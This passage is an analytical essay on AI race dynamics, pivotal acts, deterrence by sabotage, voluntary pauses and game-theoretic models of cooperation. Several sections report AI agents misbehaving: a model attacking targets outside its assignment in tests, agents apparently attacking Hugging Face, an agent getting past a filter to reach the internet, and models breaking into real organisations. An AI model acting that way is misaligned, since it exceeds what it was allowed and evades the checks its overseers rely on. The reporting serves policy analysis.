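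Plan A deliberately lets compute grow. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* explains that the plan favours progress from chips, which inspectors can guard, over progress from algorithms, which leak. Extra compute would also let companies use safer but less efficient designs. If the deal failed and the new data centres were destroyed, each side would go back to an agreed reserve of chips. The hardwired pause might let companies serve more customers without giving a cheater much more capacity to train, because it would use inference-only chips.

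Cheaper inspections are the other major way to make an agreement last longer, and governments can work on them before any agreement exists. Devices that check what chips are running would probably do more to help an agreement last than to help it start, since counting chips can begin without them. Better security also helps. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time at the start, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3 months.

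Governments could also agree to several short pauses instead of one long one. A follower that needs twelve months to catch up gains little by cheating on a pause that ends after ten months. If compute kept growing, each renewal would have to be shorter than the last. Each renewal would also give governments an easy chance to leave. But a short pause needs less inspection, and two governments that have never inspected each other's data centres are more likely to agree to ten months than to five years.

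## Is acting alone faster, and is it the only alternative?

Even a ten-month pause needs two governments to agree on it, and people who favour acting alone expect to save the time spent negotiating. Some unilateral steps are quick. A company can stop its own training within days, and an air force can destroy a building in one night. But a pivotal act would probably take longer than the time available, because no developer has the means to carry one out. Air strikes have usually delayed the programmes they targeted by months or a few years.

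### What a developer would need

Before its rivals catch up, a developer planning a pivotal act needs an AI system powerful enough to stop every other project, good reasons to trust that system, the physical means to carry out the plan, and some way to survive the reaction of governments. If rivals stay as far behind as they are now, Chinese companies would catch up in four to eight months, and another American company perhaps in only weeks.

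Trust is probably the hardest of these to get. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). AISI had also tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in simulation, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a developer that can't keep a model from attacking the wrong computers has little reason to trust a much stronger one with everyone's.

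The physical work takes time too. In a 2022 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who had worked on hardware projects estimated that thinking of a solution was less than 1% of the effort, and the rest was building, testing and fixing. A superintelligent system might design new machines quickly, but people would still have to order parts, which took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive in normal times and up to a year during the chip shortage. Someone replied that living things copy themselves from simple ingredients, so an AI could design machines that did the same. The commenter answered that somebody would still have to build the first one. A purely digital attack would not need factories, but companies keep backups and spare machines, so many would recover.

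Another commenter expected every government to treat the developer as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories, so the developer would need an AI that could defeat all their armies. This commenter thought making such an AI safe would be no easier than solving alignment completely, which a pivotal act was supposed to make unnecessary. A defender of pivotal acts agreed that destroying chips would achieve little unless something also kept people from making new ones, but thought subtler methods might not provoke governments.

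The US government might stop a developer before the developer could act alone. In June 2026 it got Anthropic to switch off two models within hours, and it could presumably move as quickly against a company it suspected of preparing an attack.

### Critch's objection and Wentworth's reply

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, started that discussion. He had heard the argument for a pivotal act from dozens of people, and at least a dozen of them were serious. He accepted the premises about diffusion and carelessness, but denied that the first group to build AGI must therefore use it to shut down the rest.

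His reason was that the company doesn't have to do everything itself. Before it has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. He also expected a company planning an attack to frighten its rivals and struggle to keep its staff together.

Critch thought humanity should develop ways to forcibly disable AI hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country built one unsafely. But he objected to AI companies planning their use. He argued that attacking other people's property is already dangerous, and that it would be more dangerous if the attack were carried out by an AI that may be deceiving its owners.

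The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, which includes making viruses more dangerous, even though regulators had plenty of ideas and everyone had seen frightening demonstrations. He asked how a demonstration by an AI company would lead governments to act together when those had not. AI also seemed harder to him, because people know what a plague is, while the worst problems with AI are hard to notice and there is far more money in AI.

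Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the unilateral act while ignoring the effects of intending it. Wentworth agreed that the intention would cause trouble, but said this didn't settle the question because Critch had never compared the two approaches. Wentworth estimated that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for other people's reactions.

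He gave no calculation, and the claim can be true only if joint action has a 1% chance of success or less. Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, and a unilateral act can be at most 100% likely to work. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. If it is right, unilateral action could be at most 20 times as likely to succeed, and it probably has no advantage once the estimate accounts for trust, factories and armies.

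Wentworth's doubt about demonstrations has held up better. Anthropic's Mythos was almost exactly the kind of evidence Critch had in mind, and it brought Washington and Beijing into talks within weeks. But the two governments have agreed only on a channel for incidents and some general promises. Critch was right that a company can move governments by showing them what its AI can do, though Wentworth had reason to doubt that they would move far.

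Scott Alexander took a position between them. He agreed that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act. But he thought well-meaning people who found themselves able to commit one should consider it, because having that ability would show that time was short and regulation had failed. He thought the danger of acting before the AI was safe should be weighed by ordinary cost-benefit judgement. That leaves the decision to people who would be under great pressure and whose main adviser might be the AI itself.

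### The challenge to ban gain-of-function research

Yudkowsky said Critch's emergency shutdown tools sounded "obviously impossible in real life." He suggested that the optimists first get gain-of-function research banned, which he thought should be much simpler. If they managed to build the shutdown tools, he would change how he spoke about pivotal acts. A commenter answered that governments had done difficult things before, such as setting up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

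In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, adapted bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. The outcry led the researchers to agree to a temporary moratorium, according to ASBMB, an American society of biochemists. The US government paused new funding for such studies in 2014, after accidents in government laboratories, and lifted the pause in 2017.

The United States has since gone further. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a new policy within 120 days, but officials published it almost 15 months after the order, on 28 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the policy ends federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research at home and abroad. Scientists doing grey-area work can still get funding after a review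 that includes an independent body, and those who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The virologist Wain-Hobson, who has campaigned against these experiments for years, welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and notes that it would cover the bird flu work that started the argument.

So the optimists have met part of Yudkowsky's challenge, a little over four years after he made it. But the headline of CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* overstates the policy, which cuts off federal money without making the experiments illegal. Foreign governments and private funders can still pay for them. Cutting off federal money would be nearly useless against AI, because private companies pay for most of the leading models.

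The biological case may also be a poor guide. Six months after the exchange, the US government banned sales of the best AI chips to China, which was far more disruptive than anything it had done about viruses. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that millions of deaths clearly traceable to a large technology company would nearly shut down AI research. On this account, Covid had no such effect on American virus laboratories because it didn't come from them. That is plausible, but governments would have to wait for the disaster, and a disaster caused by superintelligence might leave nobody to write the rules.

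### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A state could try to stop a rival with threats alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the great powers are heading that way anyway. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

They reason that a state whose rival is close to superintelligence would fear that the rival may gain a decisive military advantage or lose control of the system. Either would threaten the state's survival, so it would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. If both sides expect this, neither tries to build superintelligence. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

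Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium for much the same reasons as people who favour a pivotal act. They argue that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, that nobody could verify compliance, and that states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. MAIM does not require a treaty, so in principle it could work as soon as both sides believed the threats. Unlike with a pivotal act, neither side wins, because each gives up superintelligence to stop the other from getting it.

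Whether the threats would work depends on what each side can see. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual sabotage as a possible default, but notes that it is stable only if each country can see and disrupt the other's work well enough. A government that can't tell an ordinary training run from a decisive one will strike too early or too late. Inspectors under a treaty would look for much the same information as spies. Unlike spies, they would need permission to collect it, but they could ask to see the logs.

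*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence has the advantage of slowing both sides down, whereas racing speeds them both up. Its drawback is that it works by threatening military escalation. If companies made their projects very hard to hack or sabotage, the threat would rest entirely on missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. But better security is also one of the main ways to stop rivals from stealing the leader's work, so a country that protects its models from theft also takes away the other side's mildest means of deterrence.

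Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. On this view, the threat of sabotage exists whether or not anyone recommends it, and governments should focus on making it stable. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that the doctrine would create the danger. It is less helpful for dealing with a careless project, whose owners may not notice that they have crossed a line, or may trust their engineers too much to care.

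### How much delay have strikes on nuclear programmes bought?

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, about eight months after its cabinet approved the plan. The reactor was still unfinished, and Iraq never got it running. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a slower and harder technical path. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said the staff grew from 400 to 7,000, but he exaggerated other things, so the numbers may be too high. Inspectors discovered how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

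The best case for force is Syria, where Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor in September 2007. Syria had relied on North Korean help and never rebuilt the reactor. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke about a tenth of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around the end of 2009. Unlike Syria, Iran could make its own equipment, and it replaced the centrifuges within months.

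In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. According to a leaked early American intelligence assessment, the strikes set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months. The Pentagon said one to two years, and the CIA's director said key facilities would take years to rebuild. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

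These raids looked quick because people had spent years preparing them. General Dan Caine, America's top military officer, said that an officer and a colleague had studied the underground site at Fordow for more than 15 years before the bombers reached it. If we count only the night of the raid, then for the test ban we should count only the ten days that diplomats spent negotiating in Moscow.

An AI programme has some weaknesses that a nuclear one lacks, because the largest data centres are above ground and use as much electricity as a city. But the owner can copy a trained model onto a few disks, and the researchers would still know how to build the next one. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up a 100,000-chip data centre in Memphis in 122 days. Training a leading model takes another four to six months. A state that destroyed such a site might therefore delay the owner by eight to ten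 months if replacement chips were available, and for longer if they weren't.

Suppose a treaty takes 30 months, the window is six months, and negotiations start only when the window opens. A strike would then have to add 24 months of delay. The Pentagon's upper estimate of how long strikes set back Iran's nuclear program is just long enough, and the leaked estimate is far too short. A strike would probably also slow the negotiations, as it slowed inspections in Iran, so the attacker would need more than 24 months.

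The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Several prominent people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, later urged it to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets could build a large arsenal. The government declined. The Soviet Union caught up, and the two countries came close to war over Cuba, but they also signed a test ban treaty and later agreed to limit their missiles. One lucky outcome doesn't prove that waiting was the better choice, but it does show that intelligent people can be wrong even when they are very sure they have no choice but to act before it is too late.

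### Companies that stopped by themselves

A developer can also pause its own work, which needs nobody's consent and threatens nobody. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. On 20 July it found that its agents had probably carried out that month's attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. It began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run.

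The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

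Anthropic was more selective. After its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to Amodei, its next model also started training at least six weeks late.

In September OpenAI restrained itself within five days of the incident, far faster than governments could have agreed on a treaty. The pauses also gave engineers time to repair faults that had already let agents get into other people's computers. By withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI left the developers trailing it with one fewer model to distil.

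However, the competition continued. Musk's company released Grok 4.6 during OpenAI's August troubles, DeepSeek released an experimental model nine days later, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

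A leader with a six-month lead that stops for six weeks gives up at most a quarter of it, and probably less, because followers have less to copy while the leader waits. Companies can evidently manage short pauses, but a pause long enough to solve alignment would be harder. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

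### Steps between a strike and a treaty

In his follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through separate acts. He admits that coordinating them takes more effort, but thinks this approach may be more feasible and would involve less extreme risks than one decisive act. Governments and companies have tried several such steps, at very different speeds.

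| Step | Date | Speed | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | March 2023 | Took effect within about a day | One product in one country |
| EU duties on the most powerful models | Enforceable from August 2026 | 44 months after ChatGPT's release | Models on the European market |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | 12 September 2026 | OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge within days | Nothing directly |
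| US–China incident channel | 25 September 2026 | Under six months after Mythos, but not visibly open by the end of November | Nothing directly |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | 17 days after Amodei's essay | Six companies' internal procedures, voluntarily |

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that independent evaluators first work inside AI companies, that the industry next coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

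The companies could admit evaluators quickly because each can do so on its own. An agreement on pace is harder. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so the companies would probably want government permission first. The agreement would also have to include firms like Meta that see no need for it. Evaluators could still make the later steps faster, because they would learn how to check a company's claims before a treaty depended on those checks.

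The White House accord came together just as fast. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for AI safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Such an accord can still have value. The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 also rested on public statements, and it lasted 34 months. But each nuclear power could usually detect the others' tests from abroad, whereas the accord does not limit how capable a model may be, so rivals have no comparable violation to watch for.

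Countries without a leading AI company can set conditions for access to their markets. Italy's data protection authority did this with ChatGPT, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later after making changes. The same authority moved against DeepSeek's app in January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Regulators can evidently act within days if they already have a law to use, while the EU needed more than five years to write a new one and put it into effect. But the loss of Italian customers gives a company much less reason to give up superintelligence than to change a privacy notice, and a company could keep developing a model that it never sold in Italy.

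A larger coalition would have more leverage. In late 2025 Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and several colleagues proposed that middle powers jointly restrict trade with any country pursuing superintelligence, and keep adding members until even the superpowers found it too costly to stay out. The Netherlands and Japan would be especially useful members because they make chipmaking machines, but they took nine to eleven months to match American export rules even with Washington pressing them. They would presumably take longer to defy Washington, which could retaliate with tariffs or threaten to withdraw military protection.

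Developers could also make conditional commitments to stop if their rivals do. A company can write one quickly and gives up nothing until the others join. In an early example, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to help it, if that project shared its values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI has never announced that this condition was met, and it would decide whether a rival qualified.

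The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has the same weakness on a larger scale, since it takes effect only when all 44 named states have ratified it. A useful condition for AI would name a few companies and a limit that outsiders can check, such as a maximum size for training runs. Anthropic's new policy suggests that some companies might accept such an offer, because a company that refuses to pause when rivals are close might agree to if they paused too.

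An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of those companies at once, since each government can already give orders to its own developers. The two governments could also deal with third countries without having to persuade or bomb them. Projects elsewhere mostly depend on American-designed chips, and the November 2026 rule already requires licences for some data centres anywhere in the world. If the two governments agreed to limit training, Washington could attach the same limits to those licences within weeks. Finding the chips already sold would take much longer.

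## Does believing the window is short make it shorter?

Neither the United States nor China would hold back its own companies unless both believed there was time for an agreement. If they think there is no time, each has a reason to speed up its AI programme. If one does, the other notices and speeds up too, and both conclude they were right to hurry. The length of the window therefore depends partly on what people believe about it, though those who argue for acting alone treat it as a fact about technology.

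Hurrying shortens the time before anyone reaches a dangerous capability. Suppose a treaty needs 30 months, the first dangerous system is 24 months away and other developers are six months behind. The treaty would be ready just as those other developers built their own. If fear of losing makes every developer work 25% faster, the others get there after 24 months and the treaty is six months late.

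The effect on the window itself is less certain. A leader that speeds up could pull away from its rivals, or it could help them catch up, as Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026).

This suggests that governments could lengthen the window by reassuring their rivals, which the case for acting alone leaves out. It doesn't show that the window is long, because believing that it is short may have made it short.

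### How plans for a pivotal act frighten rivals

Andrew Critch thinks planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. If a company intends to disable its competitors' hardware, word will spread, because employees leave and talk. Competitors then have reason to fear for their property and their physical safety, since an attack on a data centre could accidentally hurt the people inside. Critch expects them to become more desperate, take more risks and spend less effort on safety. They would also believe that the winner gets to decide the future and apply its own theory of how to make AI safe, so coming second would seem much worse than in ordinary business.

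Critch also expects that once the company had a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves or shut the company down.

No company is known to have announced such a plan, so nobody has been able to test this. But states do announce hostile plans. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point to American calls for democracies to use AI to gain lasting military superiority. They think these calls give China and Russia good reason to worry and, like Hendrycks and colleagues, expect that a threatened country might attack data centres rather than wait.

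According to Katzke and Futerman, a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, if it can keep its project secret, or if its rivals believe they can still win. The first condition contradicts the reason for racing, and the size of the data centres makes secrecy unlikely. If rivals believe they can still win, the race is close and the state may lose it.

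### Why cooperation needs a future

Rivals who don't trust each other can still restrain themselves if each expects to deal with the other again. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in every round, two developers each choose to work carefully or to race. If both are careful, they get 3 points each. If both race, they get 1 each. A developer that races against a careful one gets 5, and the careful one gets nothing. In a single round, racing earns more points whatever the other developer does.

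Now suppose there is a chance p of another round after each one, and both developers follow the same rule, which is to be careful until the other races and then to race for ever. Being careful throughout is worth 3 points times the expected number of rounds, which is 1/(1 − p). Racing immediately brings in 5 points once and 1 point in every later round. Being careful is therefore at least as good if

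3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p)

which simplifies to p ≥ ½. At exactly one half, the developers expect two rounds, counting the present one.

| Chance of another round | Expected rounds | Points from staying careful | Points from racing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 15 | 9 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 5 | 5.67 |

The developers in the last row have the same payoffs and the same rival as those in the first, but they race because they think there is little time left. Persuading two careful developers that the race is nearly over can be enough to end their cooperation, even if the claim is false.

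Cooperation also depends on the length of a round, which is the time it takes each developer to see what the other has done and respond. If that takes six months and both expect the race to be over in nine, they expect only 1.5 rounds, too few for cooperation. If inspectors report every month, the same nine months contain nine rounds, which is plenty. More frequent monitoring can therefore make cooperation possible even when developers expect the race to end soon.

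The calculation shows when cooperation is possible, not that it will happen. If two developers each expect the other to race, both will race no matter how many rounds remain. In a 2005 experiment, the economist Pedro Dal Bó had students play prisoner's dilemmas, some of fixed length and some in which a random draw decided whether there would be another round. The students cooperated more when another round was more likely, but many still defected when, in theory, cooperation could have left them better off. The game also treats every round as equally important, whereas a single round of an AI race might decide the outcome.

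### How a close race makes teams careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a winner-take-all race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

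A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them, so at full enmity (e = 1) a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. The table applies their formulas to four examples.

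| Example | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams that know less are safer because none of them can tell whether cutting corners would help. If each team knows only its own capability, it takes big risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If every team knows every other team's capability as well, even a strong leader takes risks when the runner-up is close. This is usually more dangerous than teams knowing only their own capability when skill matters a lot. The last row is an exception because teams that don't mind losing so much take fewer risks once they can see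 a gap in capability.

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The lead is the closest thing in the model to the length of the window. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If it wrongly believes that it is only 0.3 ahead, it chooses 0.3 and the chance rises to 70%, even though the rival is no closer.

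More teams also tend to make the race more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey in which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes were probably far too small to win, but a race favours whoever is most willing to drop precautions.

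### When it helps to know the rival's strength

In that first model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states again trade safety against performance, but a lead only makes winning more likely, by an amount that depends on a number called decisiveness, m. A state that is ahead by 0.2 after subtracting safety has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 98% when m is 20.

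Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because a small shortcut is then more likely to win. Decisiveness also determines whether it helps to know the rival's capability. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close both cut corners. When luck matters a lot, the first effect is stronger and openness makes the race safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness becomes the more dangerous option once decisiveness (m) passes about 6.

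They also suggest that people who expect quick and certain progress probably believe the race is decisive. Believing in a short window would then have the same effect as a higher m, making both states less careful. For this reason Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that unfounded hype about rapid AI progress could raise the risk unnecessarily. They considered the hype unfounded partly because experts thought human-level AI was decades away, but that evidence looks weaker now that language models have improved so much.

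The race is even more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster, because each state then benefits less from its own caution. Such a race fits the worry about careless AI projects better than one in which only the winner can.

These results are awkward for people who want more openness about AI. Public benchmarks already show American companies that their closest competitors are at most weeks behind. If those companies also think a few weeks could decide the race, this information probably makes them less careful. Treaty inspections would also reveal capabilities, but the model doesn't include agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role when agreements are possible, because each side can make its restraint depend on the other's.

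### Is racing in anyone's interest?

Katzke and Futerman think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong game. In their example, an American government is 90% sure that it could control a superintelligence, so building one carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, which it considers just as bad as the catastrophe, so it builds. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, it would hold back. An American project would presumably make a Chinese one more likely.

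They argue that if racing is as dangerous as its supporters' own assumptions imply, each state would rather that nobody built superintelligence than win a race to build it. This is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, both states get 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. If joint restraint were worth 3 points instead of 10, that threshold would rise to one in two.

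In a trust dilemma, cooperation can survive even if there's only one round left, because a state gains nothing by racing when the other holds back. Urgency then weakens cooperation mainly by making each side less confident in the other. Katzke and Futerman think imperfect inspections would be enough to restore that confidence. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

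The weak point is the assumption that governments see the danger. A president who trusts American engineers to control AGI will see it as a prize that China might take first. *Against racing to AGI* notes that, on the racers' own view, the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, so each side should race whatever the other does. The two accounts disagree about how dangerous racing is and how likely a rival is to respond to it, and more game theory won't settle either question.

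### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved a player one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but each unsafe choice increased the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The design resembles the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which careful developers also pay more and move more slowly.

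The experimenters set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. They had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, with odds roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the fullest analyses. Those who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead, but this difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

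This fits the idea that racing leads to more racing. But the experimenters found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another team should repeat the study before anyone relies on them. All the participants played a race of the same expected length, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people think time is short. Unsafe players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless AI developer might harm everyone.

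### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and many of the physicists who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, had fled Hitler and thought they were in a race with Germany.

In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Americans didn't know this and kept accelerating their own project, which cost 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), the scientists who pushed for the American project in 1942 were right to do so, given how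 little they knew.

Late in 1944, American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but by July, when the Americans tested the first bomb, the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but the Americans had calculated before the test that this was very unlikely. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

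The German case shows only part of the spiral, because the Americans' hurry didn't make Germany go any faster. It did help the Soviet Union, whose spies stole enough from the Manhattan Project to save the Soviet programme perhaps a year or two, so the race against Germany shortened the later American monopoly. The Manhattan Project also continued after the fear of a German bomb, which had started it, was gone.

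### The missile gap

In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have several hundred intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Army and Navy disagreed, but officials largely ignored them. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States about 40.

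The buildup continued anyway, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. The Soviet Union, which was in fact behind, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up the difference. By 1972, when SALT I froze the numbers, it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead had helped to create an arms race, though the two countries were bitter rivals and would probably have built large arsenals in any case.

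Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States might not have raced if the Soviet Union had proved how many missiles it had. But it had almost none, and Khrushchev was trying to hide that. A weak state may fear that revealing its weakness will invite an attack, so the side that most needs to calm its rival may be the least willing to offer proof.

A similar mistake helped undermine the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme partly because it believed the United States was cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

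Writers on AI like to cite these cases because the fears turned out to be wrong, but it would be easy to find cases where governments worried too little. American officials, for example, expected the Soviet Union to take several years longer than it did to build an atomic bomb. Governments evidently both overestimate and underestimate their rivals, but they have usually forgiven unnecessary races more easily than lost ones.

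### Race talk in Washington and Beijing

In 2017 China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to that plan. That year, Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies described a technological contest at least as important as the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic.

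American officials soon talked the same way. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Early in his second term, President Trump cancelled President Biden's order requiring some AI companies to report safety information. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and proposed removing rules that slowed companies down. Chinese officials use the word "race" less and stress cooperation, but China's 2030 target is also a claim to leadership, and Americans read it as one.

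In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the danger of an actual race from the danger of talking about one. They warned that talk of a race could by itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. Transformer argues that talk of a race has since damaged international cooperation and distorted the debate about regulation in both countries.

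It is hard to tell how much of this competition the talk has caused. Companies would compete for customers even if no politician had ever mentioned China, and the rivalry between the two governments is real. The talk has most clearly affected regulation, because a company that dislikes a rule can now oppose it on patriotic grounds by saying "China will win." Companies may repeat the claim without believing it, but Chinese officials cannot easily tell whether they believe it.

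### Safety rules that depend on rivals

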